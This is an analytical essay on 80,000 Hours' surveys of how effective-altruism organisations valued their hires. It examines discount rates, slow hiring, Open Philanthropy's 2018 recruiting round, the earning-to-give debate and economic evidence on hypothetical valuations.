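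Part of the trouble was that a few respondents told 80,000 Hours they had given the second person little value because their organisation did not need two people with the same skills. The question allowed the second person to work elsewhere in the community, but this was easy to miss. Suppose a leader thinks the second person is worth only a fifth as much as the first, so the two together are worth 1.2 hires. If he is indifferent between one hire now and two in six months, his true annual discount rate is 1.2 squared minus one, or 44%, rather than the 300% implied by valuing both people equally.

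There are also good reasons for a high rate. A project might collapse if it can't fill a post at once. A leader might believe the problem is so urgent that any delay is dangerous, as a safety researcher would if she expected very powerful AI within a few years. Someone hired today can also manage or recruit others later, so the benefits of hiring early grow over time. And if the community will soon have plenty of people with a certain skill, one more of them is worth more now than later.

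These reasons don't justify applying the same rate for decades. At 41% a year, one hire today is worth 32 hires in ten years, and even an excellent recruiter would probably struggle to bring in that many. At 300%, one hire today is worth about a million. Those who answered six months may have been thinking of a deadline, after which their rate would fall.

### Do the prices fit together?

If leaders really discount future work this steeply, a whole career should be worth little more to them than its first few years. 80,000 Hours noted that the difference between having someone three years earlier and fifty years earlier might be smaller than expected. We can therefore check the recruit values against the removal values.

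If a career produces the same value every year indefinitely, what remains after three years is an identical career that starts three years later. At a discount rate of 41%, that later career is worth 1/1.41³, or about 36%, of the full one, so the first three years account for the other 64%. (Real careers end, but at this rate anything after the first twenty years adds almost nothing to the total.) If a technical safety researcher is worth $2.5 million to a funder, her first three years are worth about $1.6 million.

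The $1.6 million figure falls between the 2018 median removal values of $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one. That seems about right for a researcher who could get a job at OpenAI or DeepMind but does not yet direct anyone else's work. The same calculation gives about $900,000 for the strategy researcher and a little over $600,000 each for the biosecurity researcher and the China specialist. All three values also fall between the two medians.

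The answers pass this test, but almost any discount rate the leaders gave would have passed. At a rate of 12%, the technical safety researcher's first three years would be worth about $700,000, and at 169% about $2.4 million. Both sums also fall between $450,000 and $3 million.

Assuming that the researcher is equally productive throughout her career also gives more weight to the early years. If she were twice as productive from her fourth year on, the first three would account for only 47% of the total, or about $1.2 million. The China specialist would probably spend much of the first three years studying.

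The medians also come from different sets of people: 18 priced the recruits, 24 answered the question about urgency, and 26 or 27 priced the loss of a colleague. Without individual responses, nobody can check whether any one leader's answers were consistent. The prices aren't directly comparable either, because the compensation for a lost colleague would go to her employer, while the price of a recruit would come out of Open Philanthropy's funds. An employer with plenty of money might ask for $3 million to replace work that a funder could buy elsewhere for much less. Even perfectly consistent prices could be wrong, since leaders could overestimate everyone's value tenfold and still be consistent.

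## Why organisations that prized their hires hired slowly and rejected good applicants

The surveyed organisations grew slowly and turned away people who looked well qualified, even though they would want $450,000 to give up a junior colleague for three years. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on*, published by 80,000 Hours on 12 October 2018, discussed this puzzle. It estimated that the organisations had hired 30 to 50 people over the previous year, or two to three each if divided equally among the 17 organisations in the 2017 survey.

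Some employers denied that they were short of good applicants. Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities wrote on the movement's forum that he had easily found junior staff for three charities and was having to reject strong candidates for senior posts. Money, management capacity and a wish not to grow too fast held him back. He felt no need to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations for a good hire, and wondered whether he was less picky than other employers or had overrated his applicants. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, which encourages donations to charities that fight extreme poverty, reported the same experience and called money "overwhelmingly the constraining factor". *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a blog post by a reader who had planned his career around the supposed shortage, presents both statements alongside figures from several hiring rounds.

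Their testimony conflicts with the surveys less than it seems to. The Life You Can Save was not among the organisations surveyed, and Rethink Charity, which then included Rethink Priorities, had one of the 38 respondents in 2017. In 2018, a tenth of the leaders who put a dollar value on a junior hire gave a figure below $60,000 for three years, so employers who felt as Hurford did could have answered honestly without changing the median.

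One commenter suggested that charities working on global health or animal welfare could recruit from a large pool of devoted people outside the movement, while groups concerned with the far future could not. Hurford replied that he too had selected for people who thought like effective altruists. Another commenter thought the two sides meant different things by a talented applicant. A clever stranger takes up far more management capacity than a former volunteer who knows the projects and has earned the director's trust. If that explanation is right, Hurford's shortage of managers was partly the same problem as 80,000 Hours' shortage of talent.

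### Why not pay more?

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what they would do if they tried to spend more on attracting staff, and whether side effects stopped them. Sixteen answered. Five worried that existing employees would resent a better-paid newcomer unless their own salaries rose too. One mentioned institutional limits on pay, and another thought higher salaries would look bad to donors and do little good, because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. A few doubted that the right people existed, whatever the salary. But several would have raised pay, and others preferred to spend the money on training programmes, fellowships, a recruiter or referral rewards.

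The most precise answer came from a leader who guessed that raising salaries by 50% would win over one candidate in ten, make existing staff perhaps 5% to 10% more productive, and increase total costs by about 30%. If this organisation spent $1 million a year and hired two people a year, the raise would cost $300,000 a year and bring in one extra person every five years, for $1.5 million. Subtracting a productivity gain worth $50,000 to $100,000 a year would still leave a cost of at least $1 million for that person. The median leader in 2017 valued a junior hire at $250,000 and a senior one at $1 million, so an employer could value its hires about as much as the median leader did and still have no reason to raise pay.

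Most of that money goes to people who would have worked there anyway. If the employer could find the one wavering candidate in ten and offer only that person a 50% premium on a $60,000 salary, the premium would cost $90,000 over three years, well below either median. The worry about resentment rules this out.

A reader whose feedback appears in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* objected that a shortage only makes sense at a given price, since onions may be unavailable at ten rupees a kilo and plentiful at thirty. The reader asked whether organisations desperate for researchers had raised salaries a lot, and suggested that any that couldn't afford to were short of money after all. The objection is strong against the leaders who said that suitable people didn't exist, since few of them seem to have tested this with a much higher offer. The belief that altruistic candidates don't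 need more pay is also doubtful for senior posts. An experienced manager with children and a mortgage may care about the work as much as a new graduate and still be unable to take it at the same salary. But higher pay only produces more applicants, and Hurford already had more good ones than he could take on.

### What money could not buy

Years earlier, people who wanted GiveWell to research more charities had similarly asked what harm there was in hiring more staff, since it had the money. GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013) answers that a new employee usually reduces what an organisation can do at first, because senior staff have to train her, check her work and learn what they can rely on her for. GiveWell had run into serious problems when it skipped these steps and used a newcomer's work unchecked.

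GiveWell could not tell in advance who would do well. Some of its outstanding employees had looked borderline on their résumés and in interviews, while some applicants who had seemed excellent turned out to be a poor fit. It therefore preferred to try people out, but its research changed so fast that it often lacked tasks that a beginner could do and a manager could assess. Six to twelve months or more could pass between starting a search and the new person's first day. Some hires had taken up more time than they saved, though the successful ones had been worth many times the effort put into them.

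Money helped more with hiring when GiveWell could define the job clearly and judge candidates by past experience, as it could with bookkeeping and simple web development. Predictable funding also helped more, because GiveWell decided how hard to recruit based on the funds it expected over the next several years. A donor who promised to give every year therefore helped it grow more than one who sent the same amount once. GiveWell offered little evidence beyond its own experience, since it would not discuss individual employees, but the head of another research institute of similar size commented that the whole account rang true.

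80,000 Hours drew on GiveWell's account in 2018. Its main point was that leaders had valued their recent hires after seeing how they turned out. An organisation deciding whether to hire again still has to find, train and come to trust someone, and the new hire may turn out worse. According to 80,000 Hours, a substantial fraction of hires leave before long even at well-run projects, and are a net loss. One disgruntled employee can demoralise a team and undo the work of several good ones. Groups with unusual moral views also had to be cautious because they could not rely on common sense to keep a newcomer in agreement with everyone else.

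Organisations also had limited room for newcomers. Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, had advised 80,000 Hours to hire slowly, and 80,000 Hours thought that small organisations could absorb only so many people a year without confusion and conflict. It said the groups surveyed each had fewer than 30 people, though this can't have been true of DeepMind or OpenAI.

A limit of this kind can explain both the high prices and the rejections. An institute that can hire only two people a year might have five applicants, who would add $300,000, $220,000, $200,000, $180,000 and $150,000 over three years, after all costs. It would hire the best two and reject three others who would also have been worth having. If a surveyor then asked how much money it would want in exchange for losing its best new hire and leaving her place empty, the director could honestly answer $300,000. Yet a sixth applicant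 worth $210,000 would add nothing, because he would not be hired, and one worth $260,000 would add only $40,000, by displacing the person worth $220,000.

In the discussion of a later forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, one participant argued that if organisations cannot absorb the people their cause needs, they should put money and effort into middle managers, onboarding and training. Management tied for second, behind good judgement, among the skills that leaders surveyed in 2017 said they needed. But organisations also have to find, train and trust managers, whose mistakes can do more damage than a junior researcher's. The limit on places is therefore real in any one year, but over five or ten years it is a much weaker excuse for not creating more.

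### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

Open Philanthropy is a good test of these explanations, because it had plenty of money and supplied more respondents to the surveys than any other employer. In February 2018 it advertised for research analysts who could work on many subjects. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the recruitment process and its results.

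More than a hundred of Open Philanthropy's applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. Candidates went through a résumé screening, three paid tests done from home and an interview. Of the 58 who did best on the tests, Open Philanthropy invited 17 to a three-month paid trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one person who had done so well on the tests that it didn't require a trial. It therefore hired fewer than 5% of the strong candidates, and the rate among all applicants was lower still.

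The result supports both sides. Muehlhauser called the pool of talent strong and suspected that several of the people Open Philanthropy had turned down could excel there in future, much as Hurford would have predicted. But he called the organisation's ability to assess these people and put them to use weak. Much of the work was new, so there were no finished examples to show, and staff usually could not tell who fitted the job until about two months into the trial. More money would not have solved this quickly. Muehlhauser expected that training materials and sample work could take years to complete.

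The search was expensive. Twelve three-month trials came to 36 months of pay, and Open Philanthropy also promised three months' severance to anyone who did not get an offer, which for eight people would add another 24. That is as much as 15 months of pay for each of the four people hired after a trial, not counting senior staff's time. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that recruitment took the full year, and Open Philanthropy did not plan to run such a large trial again.

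Muehlhauser's account also suggests that how much an employer expects to lose by hiring its second choice depends on when it makes the estimate. If it can't tell two candidates apart until they have worked for two months, it should expect to lose little by hiring either of them at the start, however different they turn out to be. A year later, the same employer may be horrified at the thought of having hired the other one.

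Further applicants could still be useful. Muehlhauser thought it plausible that three of the five people hired would not have applied without personal encouragement from Open Philanthropy. An able person who did not apply because a hundred others had might have been one of the five.

Other rounds were at least as selective. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* gives an acceptance rate of about 3% for two posts at the Effective Altruism Foundation in 2018. Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective* reports roughly 145 applications for one research communicator job. These ratios are weak evidence about the quality of applicants, since they include people who had no chance of being hired. Cait_Lion, the main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that she could not remember a round in which the two best candidates were indistinguishable, and that in many cases the Centre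 had left a post unfilled because nobody was good enough. Recruiters may exaggerate differences they worked hard to find, but an unfilled post leaves work undone, and employers would hardly accept that if every round attracted several people they wanted.

### Which costs remain at the time of the offer

80,000 Hours attributed slow hiring to the high cost of hiring, and wrote that the survey figures were most relevant to people with a job offer. Alexander Gordon-Brown, who later described his own years as a donor in *10 years of earning to give* (2023), thought these two points fitted together badly, because an employer making an offer has done little beyond evaluating the candidate. It still has to train her, learn to trust her and find out whether she fits. In his experience of recruiting for an organisation outside the movement, evaluation was by far the smaller part of the cost. He argued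 that every reason why hiring is expensive was therefore another reason to earn to give, which imposes no such costs.

An invented example shows how much the timing can matter. An institute would want $450,000, the 2018 median, to give up a typical junior hire for three years. It spends $60,000 of senior staff time finding each hire, then $80,000 on training and supervision beyond what an established employee needs. Seven in ten hires work out, and the other three leave early after costing a further $100,000 each.

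| When the institute values the hire | Calculation | Expected value over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.7 × $450,000 − 0.3 × $100,000 − $80,000 − $60,000 | $145,000 |
| When it makes the offer | 0.7 × $450,000 − 0.3 × $100,000 − $80,000 | $205,000 |
| After she has proved herself | No further costs of hiring | $450,000 |

Someone who could donate $100,000 a year, or $300,000 over the three years, would take the job if she relied on the survey figure. But based on the value of hiring her on the day of the offer, she would do more for the institute by donating.

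Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who had written the survey question, agreed that the figures were not quite right for someone with an offer. He thought the employer had by then incurred about half the costs of hiring, depending on whether there had been a trial. But he argued that these costs should cancel out when a donor hopes her money will be used to hire someone, because that person also has to be found, trained and supervised, which reduces the value of her donation too. They would not cancel out if the donation saved existing staff from redundancy or paid for equipment, or if the person making the choice already worked at the organisation.

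Gordon-Brown accepted the logic but doubted that extra donations would be spent on extra staff. An organisation that limits its own growth is more likely to spend them on higher salaries, advertising or grants to others, and he thought the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours had been doing this. His argument was stronger, because 80,000 Hours had explained slow hiring by saying that money could not readily buy more staff, and it can't also assume that the next donation will buy them. Wiblin's reply works best for employers like Behar's, who said they would hire more people if they had the money, but such employers are the least likely to put a very high value on a hire.

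Ben Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, suggested a simple model of why an organisation might hire rarely although each hire is valuable. Suppose it spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million worth of good. A hire who adds $1 million increases its output by only 10%, and its managers may have better things to do than look for one. Gordon-Brown replied that in this case the hire is not worth $1 million. If the managers could have used the same time to produce $950,000 in some other way, the hire adds only $50,000, and the person hired gives up whatever they could have donated. If the managers had something better to do than hire, the hire's net value is negative.

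Todd objected that once people subtract the value of the alternatives, every option except the best comes out at zero or less, so ranking the options is less confusing. This is true for a manager, who only has to choose the best use of her own week. But an applicant has to compare a job with a sum of money, so she needs to know how much the job adds after subtracting the value of the managers' time it uses.

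Todd agreed that applicants should subtract the cost of hiring them. He roughly estimated this cost at one month of a senior person's time, worth five months of a junior's, or 14% of three years' work. That would lower the 2018 junior median from $450,000 to about $390,000. One month looks much too low for the kind of search Open Philanthropy ran. Todd also assumed that respondents had already subtracted the cost of day-to-day management, but that cost is smaller for an established colleague than for a beginner.

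### What the runner-up does next

Gordon-Brown had also worked through a different reason why an employer might value an applicant much less than the movement does. Candidates A and B apply for the same post. After all costs, A would produce $500,000 worth of good a year in it and B would produce $400,000. If A stays away, the employer hires B and loses only $100,000 a year, so it should not give up more than that to have A apply. But if A does apply and gets the job, B is free to work elsewhere. The benefit to the world is

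A's contribution = $500,000 − $400,000 + whatever good B does instead

If B then does nothing useful, A has added $100,000 a year and should earn to give if she could donate $150,000. But if B finds another job where he does as much good as he would have done in the first, A has added the full $500,000. An employer who sees little need for better applicants and an adviser who urges everybody to apply may therefore agree about the two candidates.

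Gordon-Brown thought people in the movement had for some years tended to assume that B would find something almost as good. He had once found that credible, but by October 2018 he gave it less than an even chance, because he knew of many able people who couldn't get a junior job at these organisations. He thought B was more likely to be out of work for a long time, or to keep his existing job and donate a modest sum. Hurford agreed that a candidate who narrowly misses one job may go on narrowly missing others. He had just been "overwhelmed with high-quality applicants beyond our wildest dreams" at Rethink Priorities and had rejected many he would have liked to hire.

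If B has a probability p of doing equally good work elsewhere and otherwise achieves nothing, A's expected contribution is $100,000 + p × $400,000, or $300,000 at p = 50%. That contribution would at least match a donation of $150,000 a year if p is one in eight or higher.

This calculation overstates the value of A taking the job if B gets his next post by displacing somebody else. Suppose he moves to an institute that would otherwise have hired C, whose work would have been worth $350,000. B then adds only $50,000, and A's contribution is $150,000 plus the value of whatever C goes on to do. If the number of jobs is fixed, A again adds only the difference in value between her work and that of the last person in line. She adds close to the full $500,000 only if the chain of displacements ends at a post that would have stayed empty.

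Senior posts are more likely than junior ones to be empty. One commenter on the October article suggested that organisations working on the far future would take almost anyone who could run a research group or manage operations, but had far fewer junior places than good people to fill them. If he was right, someone rejected for a senior post can often find another, while someone rejected for a junior post usually either takes a place another applicant would have filled or leaves the field. Recent graduates, the main readers of this career advice, would then have the least reason to expect the runner-up for their job to do well elsewhere.

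Open Philanthropy offered some of its strongest rejected applicants introductions to other employers it knew. When Muehlhauser published his account in March 2019, he expected to wait several more months to learn how many had found jobs that way.

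## The 2019 reassessment: mistaken answers or real differences between candidates

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours reexamined its own figures and offered four explanations for their size. The leaders might be wrong. The people they had hired might be far better than anyone else they could have found. Their organisations might raise money so easily that a large donation meant little to them. And keeping someone who already knows the job spares an employer another search. 80,000 Hours thought all four contributed but couldn't say how much each did.

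An able applicant needs to know which explanation is right. If candidates differ enormously, she might be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars more than the person who would otherwise get the job. But she can learn almost nothing from the dollar figures the leaders gave if they were guessing badly.

### Reasons to distrust the answers

A leader who says she would refuse $1 million to keep a colleague could be mistaken in two ways. She might accept the money if someone actually offered it. Or she might refuse it and be wrong to, because the colleague's work isn't worth that much. A real offer would reveal only the first mistake.

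Most of the answers were quick guesses, which makes them less accurate but not necessarily too high. Suppose three directors each have a colleague worth $300,000, and they guess $30,000, $300,000 and $3 million. The median is still $300,000, but the mean is about $1.1 million. Careless guessing could therefore explain part of the multimillion-dollar means, but not the medians, which would be too high only if most people had guessed too high.

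Self-promotion would have that effect, since a high price makes both the employee and the person who chose her look good. Angelovski, Brandts and Sola (2016), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested for this kind of bias in a laboratory. Participants playing managers each recommended one candidate for a job. They then graded written answers to a business case from that candidate, from one they had rejected but had to work with anyway, and from an employee they had no say in hiring. Outside experts graded the same answers. Compared with the experts, the managers either overrated the people they had picked or underrated the people they had rejected. They graded both groups less generously when they had done the task themselves or when their grades had material consequences.

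Angelovski and colleagues also describe a 1988 field study by Schoorman at a large public organisation. Supervisors there gave better ratings to employees they had wanted and helped hire than to those hired without their involvement. Schoorman had no outside measure of performance, so the supervisors may have chosen well. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours surveys mostly ran small organisations and had probably chosen many of their recent hires, so the same bias could easily have affected them. Neither Schoorman nor Angelovski and colleagues give the size of the bias in dollars.

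Directors can also picture a hire's absence more easily than all the ways their team would rearrange its work to adapt. 80,000 Hours compared this to people's tendency to overestimate how unhappy a bad event will make them. Directors who have only two minutes to answer will struggle to think of the best uses for a million dollars, and one who can't think of any will ask for more money to make up for losing the hire.

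Jäger and Heining (2022) provide good evidence on what happens when employers actually lose someone without warning. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, they studied about 34,000 small German firms after the unexpected death of an employee. The surviving workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year and they became more likely to stay, which suggests that the firms couldn't just hire an equally good replacement. Using a model fitted to these changes, they estimated that replacing a worker cost about two years of that worker's salary. If some of the extra earnings came from longer hours, the cost was still around one year's salary. Surveys that ask employers about the costs of recruitment and training typically find about one month's pay.

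Losing a worker is therefore much more expensive than ordinary employers report, but the leaders' prices were higher still. Two years' salary is $160,000 for a junior employee on $80,000, while the 2018 median price was $450,000. For a senior employee on $180,000, it is $360,000, compared with a median of $3 million. The German costs were higher for workers with specialised skills and where few people nearby did the same work, and both conditions are broadly true of AI safety research. The good a charity does per employee may also be worth far more than a small firm's profit per employee. Even so, the gap is so large that some leaders probably imagined going without the employee's work for three years, when they would in fact have found others to do some of it.

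Some respondents probably also forgot that a departure frees managers to do other things. In one of 80,000 Hours' illustrations, an employee takes up a tenth of a manager's time, and that tenth is worth $100,000 a year. Leaving this out would add $300,000 to a three-year price, which is more than the 2017 median for a junior hire. People do neglect such opportunity costs when nobody mentions them. *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* (Persson and Tinghög, 2020) reports experiments with 957 people, including experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants playing policy makers were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a public health programme when reminded of other uses for the money. The effect was modest and involved a different kind of choice, but the survey question contained no such reminder.

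### Errors in the other direction

Some mistakes would have made the prices too low. 80,000 Hours suggested that leaders might feel uncomfortable naming a huge sum, or worry that it would discourage donors by implying that donations achieve little. They might also overlook what a junior employee does later, which might account for much of the value of hiring her. She may become a manager who can take on more staff, or leave and use her experience at another organisation.

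It is unclear how much of this belongs in the price. Under the 2018 wording, the employee stops work for three years and can then return, so her later career is delayed rather than lost. But SoerenMind, a commenter on 80,000 Hours' forum post about the reassessment, pointed out that someone who can't work for anyone for three years may find it hard to build up skills and connections. A respondent who took the question literally could have included much of a lifetime's work in the price.

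Ordinary supervisors also seem to undervalue their staff in some respects. *Estimates of the Dollar Value of Employee Output in Utility Analyses* (Judiesch, Schmidt and Mount, 1992) found that estimates of the dollar value of an average employee's output were biased downward. *Direct Estimates of SDy and the Implications for Utility Analysis* (Becker and Huselid, 1992) compared the profits of a retail chain's stores with the performance ratings of their department managers. A manager one standard deviation above average (better than about 84% of colleagues, if ability follows a normal distribution) brought in extra profit worth 74% to 100% of a manager's salary each year. The usual rules of thumb for this figure are 40% and 70%.

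Becker and Huselid had complete ratings for only 88 managers, and the standard error of their main estimate was almost two-thirds as large as the estimate, so the true figure could be much lower. The supervisors in this line of research were also judging workers in general, whereas the leaders were thinking of particular people they had chosen and trained, and may have been more inclined to overrate them.

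### Hypothetical prices in economics

The survey question asked leaders how much compensation they would need for a loss, and the payment was hypothetical. Economists have worried about both features in other settings.

In a typical experiment on losses, a researcher gives one person a coffee mug and asks how much money he would want to give it back. Another person, without a mug, says how much she would pay for one. The first sum is a willingness to accept and the second a willingness to pay. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of this kind. In the 201 experiments they used for their main analysis, people wanted on average 7.17 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The median ratio was 2.60. The ratio depended heavily on what was at stake:

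| What people priced | Mean ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Public goods and others not sold in markets | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 |
| Ordinary private goods, such as mugs and pens | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 |
| Receiving something sooner or later | 1.95 |

If the median ratio applied to staff, a director who wanted $450,000 in compensation for losing a junior colleague would pay about $173,000 to gain one. With the mean ratio, she would pay $63,000.

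A later review, *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014), found an average ratio of about 3.3. It confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary goods, and found that it shrinks when people have experience valuing the good in real markets or repeated trials. Directors have some experience of this kind from hiring people and setting salaries, but they never accept money to give up a colleague.

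Nobody knows which of these ratios, if any, fits a director pricing her staff. She is acting for an organisation and would not keep the money herself, which might narrow the gap. *Endowment Effects Within Corporate Agency Relationships* (Arlen, Spitzer and Talley, 2002) found no significant gap among people placed in the role of a firm's agents. A further test suggested that agents see what they hold mainly as something to exchange. A director is unlikely to see a valued colleague that way, and the table suggests that the gap is wider for things less like ordinary goods.

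The sums in the experiments were also much smaller. The average willingness to pay was $175 in 1983 dollars, and the ratio fell by about one point for every extra $200. If that trend continued in a straight line, the gap would disappear at around $1,400, so we can't use it to predict what happens at $1 million.

A high asking price is not necessarily an error, since an institute can reasonably refuse to give up a hire for a sum that it could never afford to pay. But an applicant deciding whether to work or donate is offering the institute a choice between two gains, a hire or a donation. Neither the sum it would accept to lose a hire nor the sum it would pay to get one measures exactly how it values one gain against the other.

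The evidence on hypothetical payments is more favourable to the surveys. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues analysed 83 comparisons between what people said they would pay and what they paid when the money was real. The hypothetical sums were 2.60 times the actual ones on average, but the median ratio was only 1.35. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a newer analysis of 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

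The exaggeration grew with the amount. In the model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who said they would pay $10 would actually pay about $10, while those who said $32.50 would actually pay about half that. The largest hypothetical sum in the data was $301, so it is unclear whether the exaggeration would keep growing up to an answer of $3 million.

These results are about what people would pay, but the leaders were asked what they would accept. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet found that people overstate hypothetical values by a factor of about three on average, and by more when asked what they would accept. Murphy and colleagues showed that this second finding depended on two extreme values from a single study, among only eight observations of willingness to accept. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) assembled 86 comparisons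 from 21 studies. Most showed no exaggeration, or less than is usual when people say what they would pay. Penn and Hu then ran a field experiment in which people named the sum they would accept for a container of honey, and found no significant difference between real and hypothetical offers.

It would therefore be a mistake to divide the leaders' prices twice, once because they concerned a loss and again because they were hypothetical. The closest evidence, which concerns honey, suggests that people asked what they would accept often mean what they say. If the same is true when people are asked about losing colleagues, the leaders might really have refused the money, though they might have been wrong to do so.

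### How much better is the best candidate?

80,000 Hours thought the employers might well have been right in some cases, because people differ so much in what they produce. It noted that some people who study productivity believe researchers' output varies 100-fold. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd give an even more extreme example: the most successful 0.5% of the companies funded by Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value.

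In most jobs, workers' output is less unequal than that. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of Daniel and Todd's review, reports that the top tenth of workers in many regular jobs produce about a quarter of the output, or 2.5 times the average per person. Differences are larger where work is complex and independent, and where its results, such as a book or scientific paper, can spread without limit.

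Differences between candidates also grow when abilities multiply each other instead of adding up. In a ten-step project that fails if any step goes wrong, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds 60% of the time.

Large differences in past output don't prove that an employer can spot the best people in advance. Lottery winners end up far richer than other players even though every ticket had the same chance. The clearest evidence that success is partly predictable comes from science, where high-school scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. 80,000 Hours guessed that expected future output is still very unequal in some important fields, but less so than past output suggests. The leaders were valuing people whose work they had already seen, so their valuations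 could partly reflect those people's past luck.

Even where people differ greatly, the best applicant may not be much better than the second best. 80,000 Hours explained in the 2019 reassessment that differences grow towards the top of a distribution. Among a hundred people whose heights are normally distributed, the tallest and second tallest differ by about as much as the 36th and the 50th. In simulations 80,000 Hours published that August, the gap between the top two applicants levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations when ability was normally distributed.

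If one standard deviation is worth 74% to 100% of salary, as Becker and Huselid estimate, then 0.3 standard deviations is worth 22% to 30%. For a job that pays $80,000 a year, that comes to $53,000 to $72,000 over three years. This is a meaningful sum, but someone who could donate $25,000 a year would give more over the same period, $75,000.

If ability instead follows a log-normal distribution in which a person at the 99th percentile produces about 100 times as much as one at the 1st, the best of a hundred applicants would typically be about 43% better than the second best. That is a big advantage, but it is well below 80,000 Hours' suggestion that good hires might be several times more productive than the next best person in the pool.

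The ratio of the best applicant's output to the second-best's is larger when there are fewer applicants. With the same distribution but only five applicants, the best would typically produce nearly twice as much as the second. 80,000 Hours also argued that jobs in the movement require an unusual combination of knowledge and that employers might already have hired most of the people who had it, which would leave few suitable applicants. That argument fits a search for a research director better than it fits Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, which attracted more than a hundred strong candidates.

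Several things narrow the gap in practice. Employers misjudge people, and the apparent best candidate's advantage shrank when 80,000 Hours added such errors to its simulation. Weak candidates often don't apply, and very strong ones may be looking for a more senior post. An employer that fills ten places at once also loses less if the last person it accepts drops out. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second.

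### What happens after subtracting management

80,000 Hours argued that costs make the differences between candidates even larger. In its example, each of three possible hires needs $100,000 worth of management time a year.

| Candidate | Yearly output | After management time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36% more than B, but once the employer subtracts the cost of managing each candidate, A adds five times as much as B, and C adds nothing.

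The example is correct, but it does less to explain the high prices than it seems to. Subtracting the cost of management time greatly increases the ratio of A's value to B's, but the runner-up gap stays at $40,000 a year because the same cost comes off both. The subtraction also lowers A's removal value from $150,000 a year to $50,000.

A fixed cost reduces how much hiring the runner-up makes up for losing the first choice. If C is the next best candidate, the employer is no better off hiring C than leaving the job empty, so losing A costs it $50,000 a year either way. A survey price that leaves out the runner-up would then be correct. This may be common for senior posts, where employers sometimes prefer to hire nobody.

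The dollar gap widens if the better candidate is also easier to manage, which 80,000 Hours thought was often the case. If A needed only $20,000 of a manager's time and B needed the full $100,000, A would add $130,000 a year and B would still add $10,000, so the gap would triple from $40,000 to $120,000. A good hire can also raise a team's morale and a bad one can lower it, which widens the gap further.

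None of these sums comes close to a million dollars a year. 80,000 Hours used GiveWell as an example to show that values that high were at least possible. GiveWell then had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to its recommended charities, or about $4 million per employee. A recent hire who improved the average impact of the recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions over three years, even after subtracting a salary of less than $100,000 and as much as $1 million a year for managers' time.

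A 3% improvement, for instance, is worth $3 million a year. After $1.1 million in costs, that leaves $1.9 million a year, or $5.7 million over three years. But a 1% improvement is worth only $1 million a year, so GiveWell loses $100,000 a year by employing this person. A director would have to know whether a colleague had made the recommendations 1% or 3% better, and it is hard to see how anyone could. 80,000 Hours stressed that it had made up these figures to show that a reasonable calculation could produce a high price. The figures do show this, but they show equally well that a small misjudgement could produce a high price.

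### Advice without the prices

80,000 Hours advised readers to set the figures aside because so much depended on which explanation was right. It told them to consider instead how much good an organisation does, how well they would fit the job, and what skills and connections they would gain.

80,000 Hours still encouraged people to find out whether they suited these jobs, but it was franker than before about the odds. Around 20 organisations had perhaps 20 to 40 openings a year between them, fewer than one large consulting firm, and accepted under 10% of applicants, sometimes far fewer. A high price put on a hire might even be a bad sign for the average applicant, since it could mean that very few people were suitable. 80,000 Hours recommended applying for other jobs at the same time, and preparing for these jobs only in ways that would also help in another career. Think-tank research, for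 example, could lead to a job in the movement or in policy.

### The genie

80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question in which a genie offers a director either a new applicant or money for any people or organisations she chooses. The question also specifies that the new applicant will be better than the next best applicant by the same percentage as the director's last hire seemed to be when she was assessing candidates.

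The draft fixes several problems. Directors are asked to judge the last hire by how good she looked before she started work, so they should not count what they learned about her afterwards. The draft also compares one gain with another. And because the money can go anywhere, directors whose own institutes have plenty can't name a huge sum just because they have no use for more.

It also introduces a new ambiguity. The genie creates an extra applicant, so if she gets the job, the person who would otherwise have had it is free to do something else. A careful director would count the value of whatever that person does instead, as well as the rest of the new applicant's career. The answer would then be close to a recruit value, although the percentage in the question encourages the director to think only about the difference between two candidates. 80,000 Hours recognised that each fix made the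 question less intuitive, which could make the answers less reliable.

Jon Behar, who had earlier said that a lack of money was holding back The Life You Can Save, urged 80,000 Hours to drop both the genie question and the old one. In his comments on 80,000 Hours' forum post, he argued that people struggled to interpret such questions because they didn't correspond to any decision people really make. He also asked who would do anything differently after seeing the answers, even if every respondent understood the question the same way and thought hard about it.

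He proposed asking employers how hard they found it to fill jobs, how their pay compared with what staff could earn elsewhere, and whether higher salaries or more recruiting would help. He also wanted to know how much money they hoped to raise over one, three and five years, and how difficult their last fundraising round had been. To learn how much an employee mattered, a surveyor could use a scale from "very easy to replace" to "transformative".

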